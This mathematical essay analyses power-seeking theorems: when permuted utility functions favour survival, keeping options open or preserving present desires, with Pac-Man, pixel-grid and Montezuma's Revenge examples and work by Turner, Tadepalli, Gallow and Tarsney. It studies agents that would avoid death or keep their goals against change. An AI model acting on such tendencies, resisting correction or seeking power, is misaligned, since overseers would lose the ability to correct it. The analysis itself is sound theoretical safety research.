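All these cases depend on whether permuting a plausible goal gives another plausible goal. Let $D$ be the set of utility functions we consider plausible, and suppose that $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, with swaps $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$. The bound from the unrestricted case still holds within $D$ if, for every $u$ in $D$ that favours $A$,

$$\phi_i\cdot u\in D\quad\text{for every } i=1,\dots,n,$$

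where $\phi_i\cdot u$ is the version of $u$ that results from the swap. Turner and Tadepalli include this requirement in their general theorem, and count only the part of each orbit that lies inside $D$.

In the Pac-Man game with three endings, suppose we consider only three utility functions plausible, which assign death, cherry and apple the utilities (10, 5, 0), (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10). The first favours death. Swapping death's utility with cherry's gives the second function, and swapping it with apple's gives the third, so the condition holds and two of the three functions favour survival. The other three permutations don't need to be included.

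The condition applies only to functions that favour $A$, so adding functions that favour $B$ cannot violate it. If we add a function that favours $A$, all its $n$ partners must also be in $D$.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the plausible functions are (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10). Neither swap of the first function gives one of the others, so the theorem guarantees nothing, but two of the three functions still favour survival. When the condition fails, we have to examine the actual set of goals to find out whether most of them favour survival.

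The weaker result for state-based rewards follows from the same condition. If utility depends only on the final state, all histories with the same final state must have the same utility. Swapping the dead history with just one living history would usually break this rule. The permitted swaps exchange the utilities of whole final states, and for the small image only eight of them move death's utility to a living state.

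### Utilities that ignore actions

Another reader of the January 2022 post was puzzled that the tendency to favour survival disappears for the whole class of utilities over action-observation histories. Many of those utilities ignore the actions, which makes them utilities over observation histories, where the tendency is strong. The reader also wondered whether making a realistic utility function depend partly on actions would solve the problem.

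Utilities that ignore actions are a very small part of the class. In the three-step pixel environment, there are 64 action-observation histories, and a utility function that ignores actions must assign the same utility to the 16 that follow death. If every utility is either 0 or 1, only one function in 32,768 meets this condition. If we draw the 64 utilities independently from a continuous range, the probability that those 16 are equal is zero.

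The whole class can therefore be evenly balanced even though this small part of it is not. The swap that balances the class pairs a function that ignores actions and favours survival with one that values particular presses after death. If we consider only utilities that ignore actions, the second function is excluded, so the swap fails the closure condition and the 16-to-1 majority for survival returns.

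Utilities that depend slightly on actions also usually favor survival. Suppose we draw the utility of each observation history independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then add a bonus between 0 and 0.1 that depends on the sequence of presses. Flipping pixel 2 is better than flipping pixel 1 in 94% of draws without the bonuses, and in at least 84% with any such bonuses. A bonus changes the agent's choice from survival to death only if it outweighs the difference in utility between the best images the agent could produce by surviving and the ones it gets by dying.

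## Environments with chance

So far, each policy in the pixel environment has led to exactly one history. If some observations are random, a policy instead leads to a probability distribution over histories, called an outcome lottery. The agent follows the policy whose lottery has the highest expected utility.

The counting theorem still requires the lotteries available after one action to contain a copy of those available after the other. A relabelling can change which histories a lottery contains, but not the lottery's probabilities.

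### Lotteries that no relabelling can match

A reader of Turner's August 2021 post gave a counterexample. Suppose flipping pixel 1 first also turns on a light that is orange or purple with equal probability, while flipping pixel 2 first turns on a light that is red, green or blue with equal probability. Every policy that starts with pixel 1 then leads to an even lottery over two histories, and every policy that starts with pixel 2 leads to an even lottery over three. Relabelling the histories cannot change probabilities of 1/2 into probabilities of 1/3, or the reverse, so neither set of lotteries contains a copy of the other.

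Turner conceded that the theorem needs such a match in environments with chance, and said that a theorem covering every pair of actions "would prove way too much". Turner and colleagues had also warned that irregular randomness can make their symmetry condition hard to satisfy, and they left the case of "almost similar" sets of options for future work.

To see what goes wrong, suppose the episode ends as soon as the light comes on. There are five histories, two after pixel 1 and three after pixel 2. If one history is worth 1 and the others 0, pixel 2 is better in three of the five permuted versions, because the better action is the one that might lead to the good history. If one history is worth 0 and the others 1, pixel 1 is better in three of the five, because the better action is the one that cannot lead to the bad history.

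These two orbits have opposite majorities, so neither action has the majority in every orbit that Turner and Tadepalli require.

### Two certain histories against four uncertain ones

The same thing can happen when the agent has further choices and utility depends on actions as well as observations. Suppose that after action 1 the agent chooses between two further actions with deterministic results, so there are two possible action-observation histories. After action 2 it also chooses between two further actions, but a coin flip follows each, so there are four possible histories.

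If one history is worth 1 and the other five are worth 0, there are six permuted versions:

- In two versions, the good history follows action 1. The agent can get it for certain, so action 1 is worth 1 and action 2 is worth 0.
- In four versions, the good history follows action 2. The agent can get it with probability 1/2, so action 2 is worth 1/2 and action 1 is worth 0.

Action 2 therefore wins by four versions to two. If two histories are worth 1, there are 15 versions:

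- In one version, both good histories follow action 1, which is better.
- In eight versions, one good history follows each action. Action 1 is worth 1 and action 2 only 1/2, so action 1 is better.
- In six versions, both good histories follow action 2. It is worth 1 if they share a coin flip and 1/2 if they don't, and action 1 is worth 0, so action 2 is better.

Now action 1 wins by nine to six. The table continues the count.

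| Histories worth 1 | Versions | Action 1 better | Action 2 better | Equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

When only one history is good, action 2 benefits from having more histories. When two or more are good, action 1 is more likely to have one of them, and the agent can then get it for certain. So the claim "for every utility function, most permuted versions favour this action" is true of neither action.

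The reversal can happen without ties between utilities. With the utilities 100, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, action 2 is better in 480 of the 720 versions. Raising the 5 to 99 leaves their ranking unchanged, but action 1 is then better in 432 of the 720. Without chance, only the ranking mattered, but the value of a lottery also depends on the sizes of the utilities.

Christian Tarsney gives a more extreme example in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. With ten possible outcomes, one action lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other action lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the rest at 1/12.

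If one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, raising the probability of the good outcome gives an expected utility of 1/4, while ruling out a bad one gives 1/9. If all outcomes but one are worth 1, ruling out the bad outcome gives 1, while raising the probability of a good one gives 11/12. The same holds for every permuted version of each utility function. Agents of the first kind are "hard to please" and favour a better chance of a rare success, while agents of the second kind are "easy to please" and favour protection against a rare failure. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

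### Drawing the six utilities at random

A probability distribution over utility functions can still favour one action. Suppose we draw the utility of each of the six histories independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the values of actions 1 and 2, assuming the agent chooses well afterwards.

$V_1$ is the larger of two uniform draws. It is at most $x$ with probability $x^2$, so its density is $2x$. $V_2$ is the larger of two averages, each of two uniform draws. One such average is at most $x$ with probability

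$$F(x)=\begin{cases}2x^2 & \text{if } x\le \tfrac12,\\ 1-2(1-x)^2 & \text{if } x>\tfrac12,\end{cases}$$

so both are at most $x$ with probability $F(x)^2$. The probability that action 1 is better is therefore

$$\int_0^1 2x\,F(x)^2\,dx=\int_0^{1/2}8x^5\,dx+\int_{1/2}^1 2x\big(1-2(1-x)^2\big)^2dx=\frac1{48}+\frac{137}{240}=\frac{71}{120},$$

or about 59%. The mean values point the same way. The mean of $V_1$ is 2/3, as for any choice between two uniform draws, and the mean of $V_2$ is lower:

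$$ \mathbb E[V_2]=1-\int_0^1F(x)^2\,dx=1-\frac{23}{60}=\frac{37}{60}.$$

Without chance, an action with four histories would be better than an action with two in 2/3 of cases. Here it is better in only 41%, and it leaves the agent with less power, measured by average optimal value. This is because averaging two draws tends to give a middling value, while an agent that takes the better of two options does best when their values differ widely.

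### Gallow's randomly sampled desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studies this effect in more general decisions in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes we know nothing about her desires. The world could turn out in finitely many ways, which he calls worlds, and Sia's desires assign each world a utility. She chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

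Gallow calls Sia's desires randomly sampled if our uncertainty about these numbers meets three conditions: the expected number is the same for every world, each number is as likely to be any given amount above that expected value as below it, and the numbers are independent of one another. He doesn't assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, so some of his results depend on which decision she faces.

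Gallow also distinguishes small-world decisions, in which different choices can lead to the same world, from grand-world decisions, in which they cannot because each world includes what Sia chose. He prefers grand worlds for questions about real agents. For example, if Sia wants to calculate the digits of π, we should not rule out that she would rather keep calculating than pause to repurpose humanity's atoms. Like grand worlds, action-observation histories record the agent's choices.

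His first result is that if Sia has two options and each leads to a single lottery, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the lotteries are. The proof reflects each world's utility around the average, so a world above the average moves equally far below it, and Sia's preference reverses. This works even when one lottery has probabilities of one half and the other has probabilities of one third, where relabelling outcomes fails.

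With three or more options, the tie can break. Suppose that the numbers also follow the same normal distribution. The spread of our uncertainty about the expected utility of an option $A$ is then proportional to

$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if Sia chooses $A$. This equals 1 for a certain result and about 0.71 for a fair coin flip. An option with a wider spread is more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. Sia therefore has a bias towards options that leave less to chance.

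The six-history case gives Sia four plans, two certain and two with a coin flip. With normally distributed desires, each certain plan is best with probability 28% and each coin-flip plan with probability 22%, so action 1 is better 56% of the time. Uniform draws gave 59%. Gallow also proves that in a grand-world decision with $n$ options, Sia chooses each with probability at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 12.5% here. (The proof requires that no two options share a world. Plans that respond differently to later random events may overlap, and then this bound and the bias towards certainty need not hold.)

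### Later choices and changed desires

Gallow next describes a bias towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for another tomorrow, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are ten different prizes, nine of the ten plans begin by waiting. If her desires are independent and all follow the same distribution, she waits on the first day with probability 9/10, which matches a direct count of reachable outcomes.

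Gallow considers two theories of how Sia might make a series of choices. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and works backwards. The two agents can choose differently, for example when someone has predicted the agent's choice and rewarded it in advance. In the prize game they choose the same way, because Sia's desires stay fixed and nobody is predicting her choices.

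A bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk death. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her plans begin with roulette, so Gallow expects a resolute Sia to be much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

He reaches this conclusion by treating all her plans as equally likely, which overstates the effect somewhat, because the plans that begin with roulette share the risk of dying in the first round and leave more to chance than the safe option does. With at most two rounds and normally distributed desires, she plays with probability 64%, compared with 67% if all three plans were equally likely. An approximate calculation suggests that this probability levels off at roughly three quarters as the number of rounds grows. Random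 desires still favour roulette because they are not biased against being dead.

The remaining bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia will choose between $a$ and $b$, but can first change her desires so that she will certainly choose $a$. She compares the world in which she changes her desires and gets $a$ with the better of the two worlds in which she keeps them and gets $a$ or $b$. If her utilities for these three worlds are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3, as in the Pac-Man count. Gallow thinks the same mechanism applies to many but not all decisions. If Sia's only goal were to press a left-hand button, and pressing it made her want to press the right-hand one, she might do best to let her desires change.

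Gallow's calculation assumes that Sia judges the change by her present desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent could abandon a goal without being irrational, and we could not use Gallow's 2/3 to predict what it does.

### The biases Gallow does not find

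Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, new technology or resources. Each of these could give Sia more choices later or leave less to chance, but each could also do the opposite. Sia may not know what she will choose after improving her own mind, so the improvement might leave more to chance. If she is a disruptive agent, her survival might also leave more to chance. A future without humans might offer her fewer choices, because other agents often force decisions on her.

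He also argues that even if having more resources would help Sia whatever she wants, it doesn't follow that she will pursue them, since the pursuit has downsides and may fail. People often conflate these two claims. Similarly, most people could use a billion dollars but never try to make it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws a similar distinction between what would help an agent achieve its goal and what the agent will pursue.

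The failure to find a general bias doesn't rule out a bias in a particular environment. If a world records Sia's first action and her observations but not what she does after death, the pixel environment has one possible world after death and 16 after survival. Gallow's bias towards more choices then becomes a strong bias towards survival.

Survival can also have an advantage that no amount of randomness removes. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney suggests that an agent might be able to get the lottery it would face if dead by staying alive and doing nothing. If so, no utility function can make death strictly better than survival. But this requires the outcomes to be the same whether the agent is dead or idle, and they differ if they are action-observation histories that record the fatal button press.

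### Turner's remark about chance

In the August 2021 post, Turner wrote that he did not expect "any kind of interesting instrumental convergence" for utilities over action-observation histories, even in environments with chance. He did not work out any cases, because whether the theorems apply depends on the details of the randomness.

We can test his remark in the three-step pixel environment. Suppose a lamp shows red or green at random after the agent's last button press. If a dead agent sees the lamp too, we can exchange buttons 1 and 2 at the first step without changing any probabilities, so each button is still better in half of the permuted versions. If only a living agent sees it, there are 16 certain histories after death and 16 coin-flip lotteries after survival, and no relabelling matches the histories to the lotteries. The table gives the probability that survival is better when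 utilities are independent and uniform.

| Utility over | No lamp | Lamp for living agents only | Lamp for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 94% | 85% | 94% |
| Action-observation histories | 50% | 15% | 50% |

Turner's remark is therefore right if each action leads to the same pattern of randomness. Otherwise chance can create a large bias, here about 85% in favour of dying. The bias grows with the number of later options. In the six-history case, the agent had two options after each action, and the predictable action was better 59% of the time. With four options after each action, it would be better 69% of the time.

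This does not hold for every orbit, so it is not convergence in Turner's sense. For example, if only one action-observation history is worth anything, 32 of the 48 permuted versions favour survival. It is also not a tendency to stay alive or keep control. If only dead agents saw the lamp, the same calculation would favour survival by 85% to 15%.

The bias also requires the agent to care about the random details. When utilities are drawn independently, two histories that differ only in whether the lamp is red or green at the end get unrelated utilities. If utility ignores the lamp's colour, both histories have the same utility and the coin flip makes no difference. The figures then return to 94% for observation histories and 50% for action-observation histories, whoever sees the lamp.

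## Agents that do not maximise utility

The counts so far apply to agents that find and take the best available option. Real agents make mistakes, settle for something good enough, or never discover their best option. Turner and Tadepalli replace the assumption of optimal choice with a weaker one, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable when permuting its parameter can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. The parameter is usually a utility function. The procedure can be anything that turns the parameter into behaviour, including a training process that takes a reward function and produces a trained agent.

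### What retargetability requires

Let $\Theta$ be the set of parameters under consideration, and let $f(X\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the procedure with parameter $\theta$ chooses an outcome in the set $X$. In the Pac-Man game with three endings, $A$ is death and $B$ is the two fruits. A parameter favours $A$ if it makes the procedure more likely to choose from $A$ than from $B$.

A procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if a single permutation $\phi$ turns every parameter that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$:

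$$f(B\mid\theta)<f(A\mid\theta)\;\Longrightarrow\;f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta.$$

This definition assumes that $\Theta$ contains every permuted version of each of its members. Then, in each orbit, at least as many versions favour $B$ as favour $A$.

The stronger definition uses $n$ permutations. A procedure is $n$-retargetable if, for each orbit, we can choose $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ that meet three conditions for every version $\theta^A$ that favours $A$:

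1. Each permutation moves the choice to $B$, so $f(B\mid\phi_i\cdot\theta^A)>f(A\mid\phi_i\cdot\theta^A)$.
2. Each new parameter $\phi_i\cdot\theta^A$ belongs to $\Theta$.
3. Different permutations never produce the same parameter, so $\phi_i\cdot\theta^A\neq\phi_j\cdot\theta'$ whenever $i\neq j$ and $\theta'$ also favours $A$.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that every orbit of an $n$-retargetable procedure then satisfies

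$$\#\{\theta': f(B\mid\theta')>f(A\mid\theta')\}\;\ge\;n\cdot\#\{\theta': f(A\mid\theta')>f(B\mid\theta')\},$$

where $\theta'$ ranges over the versions in $\Theta$. The proof is the same count as for maximisers, with the third condition ensuring that no version counts twice.

The parameter need not be a utility function. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses death if the number is 1 and a fruit otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the choice from death to a fruit, so five of the six settings lead to survival. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, because no permutation of the parameter values changes its choice.

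The definition is broader than its name suggests, because it places no condition on parameters that already favour $B$. A procedure therefore qualifies if it ignores its parameter and picks one of the three endings at random, or if it always chooses a fruit.

A procedure can also respond to its utility function without being retargetable. Suppose Pac-Man goes left to his death by default and turns right only if a fruit is worth at least 6 more than death. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to death and two fruits. He turns right in the two where death is worth 0 and dies in the other four.

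### Rules that depend only on expected utility

Turner and Tadepalli show that a large family of decision rules is retargetable. Let $C$ be the set of outcome lotteries the agent can bring about, and $x\cdot u$ the expected utility of lottery $x$. The family contains every rule whose probability of choosing from a set $X$ has the form

$$p(X\mid u)=g\big([x\cdot u]_{x\in X},\,[c\cdot u]_{c\in C}\big).$$

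The square brackets stand for lists of expected utilities, including repeats. The rule can depend on these lists in any way, but not on the labels of the outcomes.

Suppose $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, and the swaps that produce them leave $C$ unchanged. Then for every utility function, at least $n$ times as many of its permuted versions favour $B$ as favour $A$.

To see why, suppose we swap death with the cherry and also swap their utilities. The list of expected utilities stays the same, so the rule now chooses the cherry exactly as often as it chose death before. Now suppose the rule favours $A$ under $u$, and let $\phi$ be a swap that takes $A$ to a copy $\phi A$ inside $B$. Then

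$$p(B\mid\phi u)\ge p(\phi A\mid\phi u)=p(A\mid u)>p(B\mid u)\ge p(\phi A\mid u)=p(A\mid\phi u).$$

The equalities hold because relabelling the outcomes and the utilities together changes nothing. The two weak inequalities hold because $\phi A$ is part of $B$. The rule therefore favours $B$ under $\phi u$. The earlier argument that no version counts twice still works if we compare probabilities of choice instead of highest utilities.

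This proof does not require the agent to maximise expected utility. The underlying lemma requires only that joint relabelling changes nothing and that the agent is never less likely to choose from a set than from part of it. An agent that judges each lottery by its worst possible outcome also meets these conditions.

### Histories as outcomes

The theorem requires only one number for each outcome, so an outcome can again be a complete history. In deterministic environments, the earlier counts of histories therefore apply to every rule in the family that chooses among histories.

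In the two-by-two pixel environment, flipping pixel 1 first leaves one possible observation history, and flipping pixel 2 first leaves 16. Therefore, for each of these rules, at least 16 times as many versions favour pixel 2 as favour pixel 1.

If utility also depends on the button presses, and the history keeps recording them after death, there are 16 histories on each side. Each side contains a copy of the other, so the theorem applies in both directions and the two numbers must be equal. The lack of a tendency for action-observation histories therefore also extends beyond maximisers.

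Environments with chance still need lotteries that match under a swap, whichever of these rules the agent follows.

### Six decision rules in the Pac-Man game

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to several rules that researchers use to describe imperfect or deliberately limited agents:

- A maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility.
- A minimiser picks the option with the lowest, which is the same as maximising the utility function with its sign reversed.
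- A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{x\cdot u/T}$. The temperature $T$ sets how noisy the choice is.
- A satisficer picks at random among the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold.
- A best-of-$k$ agent draws $k$ options at random, possibly drawing the same one twice, and takes the best of them.
- A quantiliser ranks the options by expected utility and picks at random from a top fraction $q$ of them. Jessica Taylor proposed this rule in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximising.

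The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under the six versions of (10, 5, 0). Each column covers two versions, because swapping the fruits' utilities does not affect whether he survives.

| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Versions favouring survival | Versions favouring death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Minimise | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
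| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 4 | 2 |
| Satisfice, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Best of two draws | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 4 | 2 |
| Quantilise, top half | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

(The first four rows use Turner and Tadepalli's figures. The last two follow from their definitions.)

The minimiser survives as often as the maximiser because the worst ending, like the best, can be a fruit in two ways and death in only one. An agent that always does the opposite of what its designer wants would also tend to survive.

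Turner and Tadepalli say that the satisficer is strictly more likely to survive in four of the six versions, as with the other three rules in their table, but their figures show this in only two. In the other four, death and one fruit both reach the threshold, so the satisficer is equally likely to choose either. The theorem still holds because it compares only strict preferences, and death is never strictly more likely than survival.

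When its choices are noisy enough, at temperatures above about 10.4, the Boltzmann-rational agent is more likely to survive than die in all six versions. Even when death has the highest utility, the agent is more likely to choose one of the two fruits than death.

Averaged over the six versions, Pac-Man survives with probability 2/3 under every rule in the table. The same is true of any label-blind rule that always chooses one of the three endings, even one that ignores the utility function and picks at random, because each ending has each utility equally often. In the pixel environment, the same argument shows that an agent choosing among the 49 reachable observation histories dies at the first step with average probability 1/49. A maximiser dies for certain in one version out of 49, while an agent that picks a history at random has a 1/49 chance of dying in every version.

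A quantiliser has a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option before the agent considers its utility. The quantiliser's top fraction is measured by this probability. Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for quantilisers with a uniform base distribution. They conjecture that it also holds if every option in $B$ is at least as probable under the base distribution as every option in $A$.

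A base distribution that puts most of its probability on $A$ removes the tendency. Suppose it gives death 90% and each fruit 5%, and the agent picks from the top half. Even when death is worth 0, the fruits make up only a fifth of that half, so Pac-Man still dies with probability 80%. He is more likely to die than survive in all six versions. The theorem therefore does not imply that a quantiliser with a cautious base distribution would tend to keep its options open.

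### Choosing a history or choosing a plan

In these definitions, the agent chooses among outcomes, and each outcome counts once no matter how many plans lead to it. Counting outcomes this way doesn't affect a maximiser, because every plan that leads to the best history is equally good, but it can greatly affect agents that follow the other rules.

The simplest case is random choice. An agent that picks one of the pixel environment's 49 observation histories at random dies at the first step with probability 1/49, compared with 1/4 for an agent that presses buttons at random. Turner and Tadepalli similarly distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is the case their theorem covers.

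Suppose a satisficing agent picks at random among the observation histories that are good enough, and that 40 of the 49 histories are good enough in every permuted version. The agent is then never more likely to flip pixel 1 first than pixel 2. Only nine histories fall below the threshold, so at least seven of the 16 that begin with pixel 2 are good enough, compared with at most one that begins with pixel 1.

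Now suppose the agent picks at random among the good sequences of button presses. All 16 sequences that begin with button 1 lead to the same history, in which the agent dies, while every other sequence leads to its own history. When the dead history is good enough, as it is in 40 of every 49 versions, all 16 of its sequences count as good, but at least one sequence that begins with button 2 usually doesn't. As a result, the agent is more likely to press button 1 than button 2 in about 80% of the versions. It still usually survives, because three of the four buttons are safe, but on average it dies about 24% of the time instead of 2%.

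This does not contradict the theorem, which starts from a set of outcome lotteries. But to apply the theorem to an imperfect agent, we have to know what the agent chooses among. This question does not arise for utilities over action-observation histories in a deterministic environment, because each sequence of presses produces a different history.

### Retargeting actions and retargeting outcomes

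The temple game Montezuma's Revenge shows why it matters which choices a procedure can be steered between. The player starts on a platform with five possible actions: up, down (which descends a ladder), left, right and jump. Turner and Tadepalli ask what would happen if every first action except down killed the player.

Suppose the designer gives each first action its own reward, and the procedure picks the action with the highest reward. If it picks "down", swapping that action's reward with the reward for any of the other four makes it pick that other action instead. The procedure is therefore 4-retargetable away from "down", and if all five rewards differ, it picks a fatal action in 80% of the ways of assigning them to the actions.

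If reward instead depends on what the screen shows much later, most permuted versions favour going down, because staying alive leaves many more final screens reachable than the four ways of dying immediately do. In the earlier case, the procedure mostly picks actions that kill the agent, even though the environment and the available actions are the same.

The first result also holds for a simple learning algorithm. Turner and Tadepalli consider one that tries the five actions repeatedly and usually takes the one that looks best so far. With a small probability $\epsilon$, it explores another action at random. After $T$ trials, it settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. Because each action's reward never varies, trying the best action once is enough, and the algorithm settles on it with probability at least

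$$1-\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{4}\right)^T.$$

If the algorithm explores on 10% of 100 trials, this is at least 92%. With enough exploration, it is also 4-retargetable, so it too would usually learn to take a fatal action.

A similar change to the pixel environment connects this example with history utilities. Suppose flipping pixel 1, 3 or 4 first freezes the image, and only flipping pixel 2 first keeps the agent alive. With three steps, the two kinds of history utility give these counts:

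| Utility over | Histories after the three fatal buttons | Histories after the safe button | Share favouring survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 3 | 16 | 84% |
| Action-observation histories | 48 | 16 | 25% |

(The shares assume that all the utilities differ.)

When utility depends on the presses as well as the images, every first button leads to 16 histories. Permuting the utilities can then switch the agent from one first button to another as easily as if each button had its own reward, so the agent usually dies when most buttons are fatal. When utility depends only on the images, different presses after death no longer produce different outcomes, so permuting the utilities mostly switches the agent between histories in which it survives.

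Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less concerning than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful in practice. The pixel counts only partly support the claim that it is less concerning. An agent retargeted over actions has no general tendency to protect itself, but it will still do so whenever its particular goal requires it. Retargetability over actions is less useful because people usually want machines to achieve outcomes, so someone who asks a robot to clean a room cares about the state of the room and will usually accept many different sequences of movements.

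### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli then drop the invented deaths and ask how often an agent leaves the first room of the actual game. They give it 1,000 steps and let reward depend only on the final observation. $O_{\text{leave}}$ is the set of final observations that the agent can reach only by leaving the room, and $O_{\text{stay}}$ contains the other reachable ones. If the agent picks a final observation with the highest reward, the versions that favour leaving outnumber those that favour staying by at least

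$$n=\left\lfloor\frac{|O_{\text{leave}}|}{|O_{\text{stay}}|}\right\rfloor$$

to one. The brackets mean that $n$ is rounded down.

The proof has to deal with an agent that leaves the room and then comes back. Such an agent can end on an observation in $O_{\text{stay}}$, which it could also have reached without leaving. But an agent that ends on an observation in $O_{\text{leave}}$ must have left. Counting by final observations can therefore only understate how often the agent leaves.

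This part of the argument is a proof if we accept that $n$ is large, but Turner and Tadepalli support that assumption only with an informal comparison. They point out that the other rooms add new backgrounds, scores and combinations of items, and give no figure for the ratio. The comparison is plausible, since the level has many rooms.

They also consider a reward that depends only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the agent holds at the end. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can also finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with that of each other item gives three copies, so at least three-quarters of the permuted versions favour leaving, at least weakly. For example, if one item is worth 1 and the others are each worth −1, the agent needs to leave in every version except the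 one where the key is the valuable item.

### Training procedures that cannot explore

A maximiser finds the best final observation by searching every possible course of play, but a trained agent can only learn from what it comes across. Turner and Tadepalli therefore treat retargetability as a property of the training procedure and power-seeking as a property of the policies it produces. The procedure takes the weights on the items and produces a policy, which may differ between training runs. The relevant probability is that of the resulting policy leaving the first room.

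DQN, an influential reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, fails this test. In published experiments, it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, meaning it never picked up even the first key. Because it never collects an item, it receives no reward during training however the designer weights the four items, and it learns the same behaviour each time. No permutation of the weights can lead it out of the room, so it is not retargetable in this sense. Turner and Tadepalli infer this from the earlier results and did not train DQN on the permuted rewards.

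The key and sword example assumes an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. Swapping the two weights changes where the agent goes only because it has already encountered both items in training. Go-Explore, a 2021 method that returns to places it has already reached and explores from there, can find many more combinations of items. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect it to be more retargetable than DQN, but they did not test this.

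A second comparison uses only two states. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for the initial state and 0 for everything else, any reasonable training procedure teaches it to stay there. Swapping the rewards of the initial state and the end of the game makes finishing the game the best policy. In 2022, most algorithms could not learn to finish the game from a single reward at the end, so the swap would not have changed where their agents went. An algorithm that explored well enough would learn both policies.

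Turner and Tadepalli speculate from these cases that impressive algorithms are often impressive because their users can direct them to many different outcomes. Better algorithms would then be more retargetable and more often produce agents that keep their options open. The examples make this plausible for exploration, since an agent cannot pursue a reward it cannot discover, but they do not establish it for capability in general. The Pac-Man player who needs an advantage of 6 before he will turn right knows every ending and its value, but he still dies in most versions. Whether training gives an agent a goal that matches its reward is a separate question.

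If every item is worth 0, permuting the weights does not change the reward function, so its orbit has only one member. Without any reward, policies trained in this game tend to stay in the first room. Even an otherwise capable training procedure cannot be retargetable over a class of rewards that includes this one if it produces such policies. Turner and Tadepalli therefore exclude this reward function from their analysis of training.

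### Unfinished learning and infinite environments

Many learning procedures approach optimal behaviour only gradually. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly updates its estimates of how good each state is and eventually finds an optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, a procedure that approaches a rule with a tendency towards $B$ will usually show the same tendency after some finite number of steps.

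Some condition is necessary, because ties in the final rule can hide a consistent preference during learning. Suppose a procedure chooses death with probability $1/2+1/t$ after $t$ steps, for $t\ge 2$, whatever its parameter. This probability approaches $1/2$, so the final rule satisfies the theorem's inequality because no parameter value makes it strictly favour death or survival. But at every finite step, the procedure favours death for all parameter values.

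The general theorem on retargetable procedures does not assume a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli say they do not see how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. One difficulty is that an infinite set can have as many members as two copies of itself combined, so "twice as many versions" may no longer mean anything.

Utilities over observation histories avoid this difficulty when the horizon is finite and each step has finitely many possible actions and observations, even if the world has infinitely many hidden states. The agent's policies must still produce lotteries over those histories that match under a swap, which a complicated hidden world may prevent. If reward depends on the hidden states, or if the episode never ends, there can be infinitely many outcomes and the difficulty remains.

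## From counts of utility functions to predictions about agents

The counts so far predict what an agent will do only if the permuted versions of its utility function are about equally likely. With the four-pixel image over 50 steps, the versions that favour death would have to be, on average, over $3\times10^{29}$ times as probable as those that favour survival to outweigh them. An ordinary assumption about which goals are likely can produce a weighting this uneven.

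### When simpler goals are more likely

A reader of Turner's August 2021 post asked whether the results would still hold if simple utility functions were more likely than complicated ones. The standard way to make this precise is the Kolmogorov prior, which gives a utility function $u$ a weight of $2^{-K(u)}$, where the complexity $K(u)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $u$.

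Rohin Shah replied that he expected much the same conclusion under a simplicity prior. For any utility function that favours death, we can compute a permuted version by running the original program and then swapping the utilities. If the swap adds only a few bits to the program, each of the $N$ permuted versions that favour survival is nearly as simple as the original, and together they far outweigh it.

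Ofer objected that the added step has to specify which swap to make. With $n$ bits we can name at most $2^n$ swaps, so naming one of $N$ takes about $\log_2 N$ bits. If the rest of the added code takes $c$ bits, the guaranteed weight of all the partners together is

$$N\cdot 2^{-(K(u)+\log_2 N+c)}=2^{-c}\cdot 2^{-K(u)}.$$

The number of partners cancels out. In the small pixel environment there are $4^{49}=2^{98}$ of them, but picking one out costs 98 bits.

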